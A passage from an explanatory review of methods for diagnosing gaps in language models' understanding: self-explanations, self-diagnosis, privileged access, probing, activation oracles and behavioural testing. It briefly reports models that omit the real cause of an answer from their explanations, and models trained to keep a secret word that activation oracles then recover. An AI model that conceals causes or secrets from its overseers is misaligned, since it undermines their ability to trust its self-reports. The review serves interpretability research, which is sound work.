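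The explanations helped when they gave a rule that applied directly to the next question, but not when that question changed a condition the explanation hadn't covered. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. A teacher reading a model's rationale could make the same mistake and become more certain of a diagnosis that is no more accurate.

### Objections and replies

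One objection is that models don't know what would change their own answers. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked models to edit a question so that they would have answered it differently. The edits usually worked, but were much larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible edit, the models usually changed too little to alter their answers. Suppose a model predicts heart disease for a patient of 62, but wouldn't if the patient were 50 or younger. If asked what age would change its answer, it might say 30, which is true but not very informative, or 60, which is false.

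This is a good reason not to rely on a model's own account of where its answers change. But an explanation can be useful without being that exact. A statement that age made heart disease more likely helps a predictor even if the model can't give the age at which its answer changes. Researchers can find that age by editing the input themselves, an approach *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* also takes.

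A second objection is that predictors can score well without an explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the output of programs that sort texts into categories, such as biographies by profession. They chose test cases so that each program was wrong on half of them, which meant a predictor that always gave the correct category would score 50%. Yet on several sets of texts, the predictors scored more than 70% with neither explanations nor examples, so they must have shared many of the programs' mistakes. Adding explanations usually helped only a little. In one comparison, a method that associated dentists with "dentistry" and "teeth" scored the same as one that associated them with "scholarship" and "professor".

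The researchers also tried replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_1", so that predictors would need the explanations. The best-scoring explanation then revealed only which category each label stood for, and nothing about how the program made its decisions.

Mayne and colleagues' formula partly answers this objection because it subtracts what predictors can do without an explanation. If the predictors ignore the explanations, the gain will be too small rather than too large. But an explanation can still help in the wrong way, which is why the comparison with other models' explanations is important.

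If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a predictor that solves every question will predict the model's answer correctly 90% of the time but will never foresee an error. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases that the model gets wrong, which are the cases that matter for finding gaps.

Advait Sarkar makes the most general objection in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, arguing that models' accounts of their output are not really explanations because they don't accurately reflect the process that produced it. Sarkar calls them "exoplanations" to emphasise that they come from outside that process, and thinks they are useful for encouraging critical thinking but not for understanding the model.

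The addition case supports this view, as does the finding that other models' explanations are nearly as useful as a model's own. But the square root example shows that a model's written steps can match its internal ones, and the small advantage of models' own explanations suggests that they sometimes carry information about the model. Sarkar's argument is a good reason not to treat an explanation as a record of how the model reached its answer, but it doesn't rule out using one to make testable predictions.

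### What faithfulness adds to finding gaps

Faithfulness matters most when a tester infers a gap in understanding from a wrong rationale. If a model states a wrong rule but reached its answer in another way, correcting the rule may not prevent the error, and the model may still understand the concept. An explanation of a concept can't be unfaithful in this sense, because it doesn't describe how the model reached an answer. If a model defines a haiku as a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, the tester needs to know whether that definition predicts which poems the model will accept as haiku.

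If a wrong rule in a model's explanation correctly predicts the model's next few wrong answers, it is useful for diagnosis regardless of how the explanation was produced. These predictions should succeed more often when the model's explanations are usually faithful, so the tester will waste less time on misconceptions the model doesn't have.

Concluding from a correct rationale that the model has no gap also requires the rationale to be faithful, but faithfulness is far from enough. A correct and faithful rationale shows that the model used the concept properly at least once, but the model may still fail to use it in a different kind of problem.

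Mayne and colleagues also test something narrower than whether a model understands a concept, because they compare predictions with what the model does, whether or not the model is right. A model that believed heart disease becomes less common with age could say so, apply the belief consistently and achieve a gain of 1. The measure would show that its explanations were faithful, but it would take someone who knows about heart disease to notice that the belief was false.

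A model can also accurately report which details it used, such as the patient's age in predicting heart disease, without understanding why they matter. The paired cases can't reveal this gap because they describe very similar patients in the same terms. Diagnosing a misconception about heart disease would require different kinds of problems, such as explaining how a treatment works or interpreting a patient's own description of their symptoms.

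Researchers could adapt the method to concepts by choosing questions on which a wrong rule and the correct one give different answers. Suppose a model says that the decimal with more digits is always larger. Under both this rule and the correct one, 0.75 is larger than 0.5, so the model's answer to that comparison would not show which rule it used. But someone who relies on the model's explanation will predict that it chooses 0.125 over 0.5, while someone who just solves the problem will predict that it chooses 0.5.

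## Asking a model why it was wrong

A tester who knows that an answer is wrong can tell the model so and ask what went wrong. The model then writes its self-report with the right answer available, which makes it easier both to diagnose the error correctly and to produce a convincing but false explanation.

### Explaining a mistake after seeing the right answer

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short exam answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The models had to match the answers to their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45. The answers go against stereotypes. The 17-year-old wrote formally about the many interpretations of happiness, while the 45-year-old wrote about season tickets for ice hockey. Random guessing would get a third of the matches right on average.

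Lee then revealed the true ages and asked each model to explain its choices.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Explanations that mention stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 14% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 60% |

The models hardly ever made excuses. A search for set phrases found only 4 explanations out of 603 in which they blamed the text or the set-up. Lee didn't count how often the models accepted blame in the other 599, some of which followed correct answers.

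DeepSeek was the most self-critical model, and it opened 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user. It was also the least accurate and the most confident. Lee concludes that the quality of a model's self-diagnosis doesn't correspond to the quality of its judgement. That seems right, but DeepSeek's diagnosis could still be true. A model that relies heavily on stereotypes should do badly on these texts, and an explanation that blamed its errors on stereotypes would be accurate.

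A better reason for doubt is that GPT-4o almost never mentioned stereotypes, even though both models attributed the teenager's answer to the 28-year-old in 25 of 42 attempts. Whether a model mentions stereotypes may therefore depend more on how it usually writes about mistakes than on how it made this one.

Lee also added a sentence asking the models to consider that writers adapt their style to their audience. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%, but DeepSeek's went from 23% to 18%, a change small enough to be due to chance. If DeepSeek had merely overlooked that writers adapt their style, the reminder should have helped. The study used only three texts, so it can't show how often models misjudge writers in general.

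Anyone who saw the texts, the true ages and the model's choices could have suggested that the model associated formal writing with adults. A model's own diagnosis is more valuable than an outsider's only if it contains something the outsider couldn't have worked out.

### Testing for privileged access

A model has privileged access if it can use information about itself that an outside observer of its behaviour cannot. To test for this, a researcher gives another model the same evidence and compares the two models' explanations.

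A test for privileged access has to compare how well two models predict both their own mistakes and each other's. Suppose model A predicts 70% of its own mistakes, while model B, reading the same record of A's answers, predicts 60% of them. The gap could come from A's privileged access to itself or from A being better at diagnosis in general. If A also predicts 70% of B's mistakes and B predicts only 60% of its own, A is better at diagnosis.

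Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for models' own explanations over those of other models. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, looked for a similar advantage in how models describe their general behaviour. They ran nine models on nine tests. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each school or university subject when the user disagrees. Each model had to predict its own rates. A correlation of 1 between the predicted and measured rates would mean that they rose and fell exactly in line, and 0 would mean no relationship.

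| What the model received | Predicting its own behaviour | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 when asked about AI agents in general |
| Its measured rates in other cases | 0.19 | 0.28 when Claude Sonnet 4 read the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 when asked about AI agents in general |

More information helped, but asking a model about itself didn't. Claude Sonnet 4's advantage could be due to greater skill, so Blandfort and Pawar also had six models read one another's records. They found no sign of privileged access, as the correlation averaged 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's.

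The self-descriptions were stable, so random variation in the replies doesn't explain the poor predictions. They were also generic. After seeing the test questions, models made predictions about themselves that correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27). Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned a general picture of AI assistants from text and describe it in the first person.

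One of the nine tests measured accuracy in each subject, which makes it especially relevant to finding gaps. When models had only a description to go on, their predictions had a correlation of 0.06 with their actual scores, compared with 0.83 for the average scores of the other models. Other models' results are therefore a better guide to a model's weak subjects than its own predictions. Models also predicted higher scores for themselves than for AI agents in general.

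However, models mostly find the same subjects hard, so this test was a weak check for self-knowledge. Only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model. The negative result is more convincing on a test of demographic bias, where models differ much more. There, models that had seen the questions predicted their own behaviour equally well whether the researchers asked about "you" or about AI agents in general.

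### Training a model to describe itself

Models may need training to report on themselves. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can learn to explain its own computations more accurately than another model can learn to explain them. They ran experiments on a target model, Qwen3-8B, and used the results as training examples.

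In one task, Qwen reads "Paris is the capital of" while the researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explaining model has to predict whether the output will change, and to what. In another, Qwen answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: A". The explaining model has to predict what Qwen would answer without the hint.

| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Replaced activations, fully correct | Removed hint, fully correct |
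|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without training, Qwen predicted that the hint would change the answer to only 8.6% of the questions, although the researchers had chosen questions so that about half the answers would change. With training, it beat Llama by 10 and 25 percentage points, which is good evidence of privileged access.

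Closely related models can share that access. In a third task, the explaining models described what kind of text produces a particular pattern in Llama-3.1-8B's activations. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 after training, but an earlier Llama model scored 77.0 and a version with further training in following instructions scored 77.1. Qwen scored 70.3. Li and colleagues think the score depends on how similar the explaining model's activations are to those of the model it explains. The training also changes the explaining model, so a model trained to explain itself is describing the version from before the training.

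These results don't contradict *Strangers to Themselves*, because the studies used different tasks as well as different training. A model's activations contain its computation for a prompt while it processes that prompt. Blandfort and Pawar say a model's rate of giving in to users across many conversations is harder to report because no single run represents it. A misconception also shows up as a pattern across many problems, so learning to report the effect of a hint may not help a model report its misconceptions. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, the models improved only on narrow predictions, and the training changed the behaviour they were predicting.

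A model can also detect what changed its answer but leave it out of its explanation. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words into questions. For example, adding "secretly" to a question in which Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report might lead a model to decide that Jordan wanted to take credit rather than to help. Training on yes-or-no labels taught Llama-3.1-8B to recognise which insertions had changed its answer, raising the correlation from about 0 to 0.54, but its explanations still tended to give generic reasons.

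Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, taught a model to mention an inserted word when that word had affected its answer and leave it out otherwise. This skill barely carried over to hints about what a user believes. The labels also came from the model before training, so some of the improvement may reflect changes in its answers. Even so, a model may have information about a cause that it omits from its self-report.

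In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to give more general descriptions of their behaviour. A model states its rule for handling a type of request and separately responds to a request of that type, and training rewards agreement between the two. The researchers can use this reward to change the explanations, the behaviour or both.

Training that changed Llama-3.1-8B's explanations made them much better at predicting its behavior. Another model wrote requests that Llama should refuse under its own stated rule. Llama refused 36% of them before the training and 92% afterwards. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model to imitate biased coins and asked it for each coin's probability of heads. For ten coins whose biases it had never learned to describe, the R² between its stated probabilities and its own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect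 match.

Training can make a model's descriptions of its general behaviour more accurate, at least for refusals and coins. This needn't involve privileged access, since a different model with similar training might describe Llama's refusals just as well. Pres and colleagues also had to add constraints because models often drifted towards vague rules such as "be safe", which are consistent with almost anything.

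Agreement between a model's explanation and its behaviour doesn't show that either is correct, so a model with a consistent misconception would still earn the full reward. Training the behaviour to fit the explanation could help a model that states a rule correctly but doesn't follow it. If the stated rule is wrong, the same training would carry the mistake into the model's behaviour.

### Testing a diagnosis by repair

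Another way to check a diagnosis is to act on it. If a model has the gap that the diagnosis names, practice aimed at that gap should remove the related errors and leave others alone. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions on borrowing wrong, and 40% of questions on common denominators. Here are some invented results after equal amounts of practice:

| Practice | Errors on borrowing | Errors on common denominators |
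|---|---|---|
| Borrowing | 10% | 38% |
| Common denominators | 38% | 10% |
| Mixed arithmetic | 25% | 25% |

This pattern would support both diagnoses. If practice on borrowing had instead left a 25% error rate on each topic, it would have worked no better than mixed practice, and the improvement would be only weak evidence about borrowing.

Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, built a system called DiagEvo that chooses a model's practice from diagnoses of its mistakes:

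1. One model writes maths questions, and a second model, the solver, answers each of them 12 times.
2. The solver's most common answer counts as correct.
3. A third model compares a solution that reached this answer with one that didn't, finds where their reasoning first differs, and describes the cause in general terms.
4. The question writer uses these causes to write some of the next round's questions.

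In one case, two worked solutions to log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3 both reached x = 3 ± 2√3, but only one checked that x was greater than 5. The diagnosis was that the other had not checked its values against the original conditions. Later, the system asked for the sum of the solutions to √(x + 6) = x. An early response accepted both 3 and −2 and gave 1. A response from a later round tested both values in the original equation, rejected −2 and gave 3.

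This is the kind of change we would expect if the diagnosis were right, but the overall results depend less clearly on it. Qwen3-8B's average on five maths benchmarks rose from 63.4% to 72.3% with a mix of targeted and untargeted questions. It reached 70.1% with targeted questions alone and 69.5% with untargeted ones alone, so about two-thirds of the improvement was possible without any diagnosis. Using a diagnosing model with 235 billion parameters instead of 4 billion added only one percentage point.

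Maths practice also raised the solver's average on general reasoning benchmarks from 33.2% to 38.8%, and untargeted practice alone raised it to 37.2%. Broad gains like these aren't evidence for any particular gap. To test the diagnosis about checking conditions, one would compare errors on questions that need such checks with errors on questions that don't.

The system is also poorly suited to finding stable misconceptions. Wei and colleagues label a cause "mastered" when the solver's answers to questions about it agree at least 70% of the time on average, whether or not they are right. A solver that never checks conditions might give the same wrong answer every time, and the cause would still be labeled mastered. If the solver occasionally did check, the system would treat the correct solution as the mistake.

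Avsian, Richardson and colleagues (*FLEx*, 2026) tried to correct a model's errors without changing its parameters. They grouped the mistakes by similarity and chose a typical one from each group. People then wrote an explanation of each of these mistakes and revised it until it led the model to the right answer. GPT-4o mini condensed the resulting 4 to 11 explanations into a short passage that went before every new question.

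The researchers tested 11 models on counterfactual reasoning, school maths, and following instructions about how to reason. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with asking the model to reason step by step:

| Source of the correction | Counterfactuals | School maths | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's explanations of typical errors | +8.7 | +1.5 | +12.0 |
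| Explanations of randomly chosen errors | +3.5 | −5.7 | +2.6 |
| Unchecked explanations by GPT-4o mini | −2.5 | −8.3 | −0.5 |
| Correct solutions without explanations | +0.3 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| The model's own critique of each answer | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.2 |

In the comparisons, adding just any explanation to the prompt wasn't enough, and neither was supplying correct solutions. The models' own critiques helped very little, but the comparison favored the people, who knew which answers were wrong and could revise their explanations until they worked. The models had to judge each answer without being told whether it was right.

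Avsian and colleagues also gave Qwen-7B passages based on other models' errors in counterfactual reasoning. The passage based on its own errors raised its accuracy by 8.1 points. The other ten passages raised it by 3.6 points on average, with results ranging from a loss of 0.1 to a gain of 6.7. Some of the benefit was therefore specific to Qwen-7B's errors. The rest may have come from gaps that the models share or from advice that would help almost any model, such as a reminder to read the question carefully.

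Even a specific improvement doesn't establish what kind of gap the model had. If a short reminder fixes the errors, the model may have understood the concept but failed to use it. Practice can also teach a model to recognise one type of question without correcting the idea behind its mistakes, so the test questions should look different from the practice questions.

A repair can succeed after a wrong diagnosis, as it often did for the simulated students in *MisconceptDialogue*. It can also fail after a correct diagnosis if the practice is too short or badly designed. Benny went back to his old rule after his remedial lessons, although Erlwanger had identified the rule correctly.

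Researchers could also test self-diagnosis more fairly by measuring how well each diagnosis helps fix the model. They could show a model and a second model the same set of the first model's mistakes, ask each to name the gap, and train separate copies of the first model on equal amounts of practice aimed at each diagnosis. If the first model has privileged access to its own gaps, practice based on its diagnosis should remove more of the related errors than practice based on the second model's. Repeating the test with the second model's mistakes would show whether one model is better at diagnosis in general.

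## Probing a model's internal activations

A model's diagnosis of its own mistakes is still text that it generates. Researchers with access to the network can also examine its activations, often with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one property from them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this work flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether networks represented properties such as word class and sentence length. A probe could reveal information that a model's explanation misstates or omits, but a high probe score is easy to misinterpret.

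### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to predict from a model's activations whether it is about to get a sum wrong:

1. Give the model several hundred sums, such as 327 + 471, and record its activations at the equals sign, just before it answers.
2. Label each set of activations according to whether the answer turned out to be wrong.
3. Using most of the sums, find the weights that best separate the wrong answers from the right ones.
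4. Test the weights on the remaining sums.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

probability of an error = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Real layers have hundreds or thousands of activations, but a simplified example might have two, with trained weights of 2 and −1 and b = −0.5. Activations of 1.5 and 0.5 give a score of 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, so the probe gives an 88% probability of an error. Activations of 0.2 and 0.9 give a score of −1 and a probability of 27%.

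Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested several kinds of probe on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They concentrated on the hundreds digit, where the model made most of its errors. One probe predicted the digit that Gemma would write, another predicted the correct digit, and if the two disagreed, they predicted an error. In the last few layers, the best probes predicted both digits with over 90% accuracy, and most of the error detectors were also over 90% accurate. Half of Gemma's answers in the data were wrong, so a probe with 90% accuracy on the correct digit must have predicted it in at least about 80% of the cases where Gemma was wrong.

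The probe might have been adding the two numbers in the question itself. To check, Sun and colleagues looked at an early layer, where probes could read the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes could not read the sum at that layer, which suggests that Gemma's later layers had done at least part of the addition. They think the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the answer instead of finding a clean copy of it.

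The error detectors also worked on word problems without further training, with about 85% accuracy. But when the researchers told Gemma that a step looked suspicious and asked it to redo the step, it corrected at most 11.8% of the 178 errors the detectors had caught. Pointing out a possible error does not necessarily help the model use the information that a probe can read.

### Why a successful probe can mislead

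A probe may have learned the task instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an older language model, to identify the class of each word in a sentence, such as noun or verb. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random class and trained the probes again on those classes. Because the classes were random, a probe could learn them only by memorising the class of each word.

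| Probe | Real word classes | Random classes | Difference ("selectivity") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes did equally well on the real task, but the small neural network could memorise almost anything, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this one, because the control gives a word like "love" the same label in every sentence, although it can be a noun or a verb.

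Labels can also correlate with something other than the property of interest. For example, a probe that predicts errors may only be detecting hard questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this by predicting one model's errors from another model's activations. The other model's activations worked just as well as the model's own for maths, and about as well for facts in two of the three models tested. The models were right or wrong together on 75% to 80% of questions, so a sign that one would fail was usually a sign that the other would too.

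When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for facts and still none for maths. This makes sense if models differ in which facts they can retrieve, while any model's activations can reflect how hard a maths problem is. A tester who wants to know whether a particular model lacks a concept needs information specific to that model, which showed up only for the factual questions.

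Much of the information an error probe uses is also available in the model's output. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed an average of 60.3% of the probe signal across 14 models. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to a detector that already used the output raised its AUC by 0.002 to 0.060. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

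Even if the information is in the activations and nowhere else, the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers change the activations and watch the output. With Gemma, they could push the activations from the pattern for 7 towards the pattern for 8 and see whether it writes 8. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) did this in *Don't Ask* with probes for states such as focus and impulsivity in eight models. They generated pairs of responses, pushing the activations one way along the probe's direction for one response and the opposite way for the other. Another model correctly picked the response meant to show more of the state in 63% to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and the state.

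Pushing a model's activations far enough in any direction might disturb the model, so random directions make a useful comparison. Martorell and Bianchi tried 20 random directions in two models while asking the models to rate their own states from 0 to 9. Only four of the eight probe directions changed the ratings more than every random direction did.

A probe that fails this check may be more interesting for diagnosis than one that passes. If a probe reads the correct sum but changing that part of the activations doesn't affect the model's answer, the model may have the information without using it. The tester still has to rule out that the probe computed the sum itself.

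### Why a failed probe can mislead

Sun and colleagues' simplest probe, which treated the digit as a position along a straight line, failed at every layer. Gemma arranges the digits roughly in a circle, and one direction can't distinguish all the points on a circle. On a clock face, for example, 2 and 10 are at the same height. A probe that measured the angle around the circle read the digits well, as did one with a separate set of weights for each digit. Someone who tried only the simplest probe could have concluded that the information was missing.

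A probe can also fail because it looks in the wrong layer, at the wrong word, or at too few examples. Sometimes the model has a gap that its activations don't represent, so the probe has nothing to find. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that a model's activations must contain its own decision about whether to refuse a question, but they need not represent whether its answer is correct, because that depends on the world.

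Misconceptions are especially hard to detect from a model's activations. Cheang, Chan and colleagues found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2026) that when a model's factual error rests on an association it has learned, its activations look much like those for a correct answer. Errors without such an association produce different activations and are easier to detect. A model with a stable wrong idea may therefore show no internal sign of error, just as Benny, the pupil with the faulty rule for adding decimals, saw nothing wrong with his answers.

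### Knowledge that a model does not express

A probe might find the right answer in a model that keeps giving the wrong one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how often this happens with facts. They pair every correct answer to a question with every incorrect one and define a model's knowledge as

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs.

The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe that reads the activations for a question and a proposed answer. Here are Gemma 2 9B's scores for the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58.

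| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. K is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Scoring each answer by the probability that Gemma would write it gave K = 3/8. Asking Gemma whether each answer was true gave 5/8, and the probe ordered all eight pairs correctly, so its K was 1.

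Across about 1,700 questions and three models, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on output. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. But using the probe to choose among the models' answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, partly because the correct answer was often not among them.

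The effect extends beyond short factual answers. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found that when a model picked the wrong value from about 50 candidates, a linear probe still recovered the right one 74% of the time. *Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025) found that a linear model trained on language models' activations estimated statistics such as county unemployment better than their written answers did. The language models had up to 70 billion parameters and included one trained to reason.

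Other experiments suggest that "hidden" knowledge is often easy to access. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. The model answered yes every time, though only half did. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. Some of that separation came from conclusions that sounded implausible by themselves, since a probe still reached 0.82 without the premises.

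The difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions almost as well, with an AUC of 0.89. The model preferred "yes" for every conclusion, but more strongly for valid ones. Requiring a larger difference before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and so did showing the model four worked examples. In models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUC was only about 0.01 higher than that of the output scores.

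A badly placed threshold can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' result, because K depends only on the order of the answers, which moving a threshold doesn't change. So models do seem to have some factual knowledge that their output probabilities don't show. But anyone who claims to have found hidden knowledge should first check those probabilities. Villuri and colleagues also had models write conclusions instead of judging them. In that test, ten visible features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did.

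Outside researchers can't probe the internals of the strongest commercial models, so the evidence about them comes from behaviour. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored nearly all the facts tested, but that the models couldn't recall 11% to 12% of the facts even when they could reason first. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the well-known ones, but without reasoning it recalled only 63% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 85% of the well-known ones. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right question may elicit some knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals.

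### Missing or not expressed

Villuri and colleagues' comparison gives a way to sort failures when a model's answers are no better than guessing:

| Output probabilities | Probe | Likely situation | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | Informative | The model has the information but answers badly | A different threshold or prompt |
| Uninformative | Informative | The information is present only internally | Training or changes to the activations |
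| Uninformative | Uninformative | No information found | Teaching the model, or a better probe |

All three are failures to use a concept, so each can be a gap in understanding as defined here, but they differ in what the model needs. A model in the middle row resembles the children whose gestures showed something they didn't say.

The middle row needs some caution because a probe that can tell right answers from wrong ones shows that the activations contain useful information, but not that the model understands it. For example, picking out "Volvo Buses" from a list requires only an association between the bus and its maker. Likewise, a probe for the correct answer to one kind of sum can't show that the model could use the same concept in other kinds.

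A model's activations can also encode its knowledge separately from its output. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trained one probe to detect whether a maths problem has a solution and another to detect whether the model's response would state this. Both probes worked, but they relied on different directions in the activations. A model could therefore represent a problem as impossible and still "solve" it, and its explanation would then make the gap in its understanding look larger than it is.

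### Tools that turn activations into words

An ordinary probe answers only the question it was trained on. Several newer tools give more open-ended descriptions:

- **Sparse autoencoders** learn a large dictionary of directions and rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few entries. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes, the entries get their labels only afterwards, when someone inspects them.
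- **Activation oracles** are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, add the other model's activations at those positions, and ask a question in plain English.
- **Natural-language autoencoders** have two parts, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train together. One model describes the activations in words, and another tries to rebuild the activations from the description. A description scores well if the rebuilt activations are close to the originals.

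Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. A secret that a model was trained to keep may be easier to find in its activations than the cause of an ordinary mistake.

These descriptions are also explanations written by a language model, and they can be wrong in familiar ways. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the text the other model was reading and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. Natural-language autoencoders have a similar weakness. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions from one version repeated an average of 11 consecutive tokens from the original text, compared with about 3 for the standard version.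 These descriptions also tend to include made-up details, and *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method that limits the growth of this tendency.

### Checking a suspected gap

Probing requires access to a model's activations, so the tester usually needs an open model or the developer's cooperation, whereas anyone who can talk to a model can ask it to explain a concept. Probing also requires labelled examples, so the tester has to decide in advance what to look for.

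Probes could help diagnose the model in the earlier example, which says the decimal with more digits is always larger. A tester could train one probe to detect which of two decimals is larger and another to detect which has more digits, then try both on pairs such as 0.125 and 0.5, where the larger decimal has fewer digits. If the model chooses 0.125 while the size probe correctly indicates 0.5, the model may have made the right comparison without using it. If only the digit probe works, the model may not have made the right comparison, or the size probe may be reading the wrong activations. Changing the activations that each probe reads would help show which comparison the model's answer depends on.

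The tester could design this test only because the rule came from the explanation. Nobody would have thought to train a probe for Benny's rule about decimal points before Erlwanger asked him how he got his answers. For now, probes are better at checking a suspected gap than at finding an unsuspected one, though activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders may eventually find such gaps from activations alone.

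## Behavioural testing

A behavioural test evaluates a model only by its outputs on chosen inputs, so it works even when the tester can't see the model's activations. BUGGY's subtraction problems were tests of this kind. Most of the effort goes into choosing the inputs, because an ordinary exam may show that a model is wrong a tenth of the time without showing what those errors have in common.

### Designing the questions

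Software engineers have long tested programs without looking at their code. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted this practice to language software in *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*. Their method, CheckList, starts with a grid whose rows are skills, such as handling negation, and whose columns are types of test. They tried it on programs that label a text as positive, negative or neutral, including commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

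The simplest tests are sets of easy items on one skill. For example, a template that combines a negation, a positive verb and a thing produces sentences like "I didn't love the food". Google's service got 76.4% of these sentences wrong. Other tests change an input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer. Swapping one place name for another changed Google's label 20.8% of the time.

A minimal pair is two items that differ in one feature that should matter. For example, "Is Mark Wright a photographer?" and "Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer?" are different questions, but the model RoBERTa treated 78% of such pairs as duplicates. A tester can also check related answers against each other. If question A means the same as B and C, then B and C must mean the same. Two models broke this rule in 9.7% and 8.5% of cases. This check needs no answer key, but it misses mistakes that are consistent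 with each other.

Here is a small test set for negation, with the share of wrong labels from three of the programs:

| Type of sentence | Example | Correct label | Google | Amazon | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no negation | "That is a private aircraft." | Neutral | 7.6% | 4.8% | 81.8% |
| Neutral, negated | "This aircraft is not private." | Neutral | 39.6% | 74.2% | 95.4% |
| Negative, negated | "The food is not poor." | Positive or neutral | 54.2% | 29.4% | 2.6% |
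| Negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Positive or neutral | 90.4% | 100% | 7.2% |

Amazon's service and RoBERTa both did badly on the second row, but the first row suggests different reasons. Amazon's service could label neutral sentences correctly unless they contained a "not", so negation was the problem. RoBERTa got most neutral sentences wrong even without a "not", probably because it had learned from texts labelled only positive or negative. It handled the other negations well. A tester who had used only the sentences with negation would have given both programs the same diagnosis.

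### Finding what triggers an error

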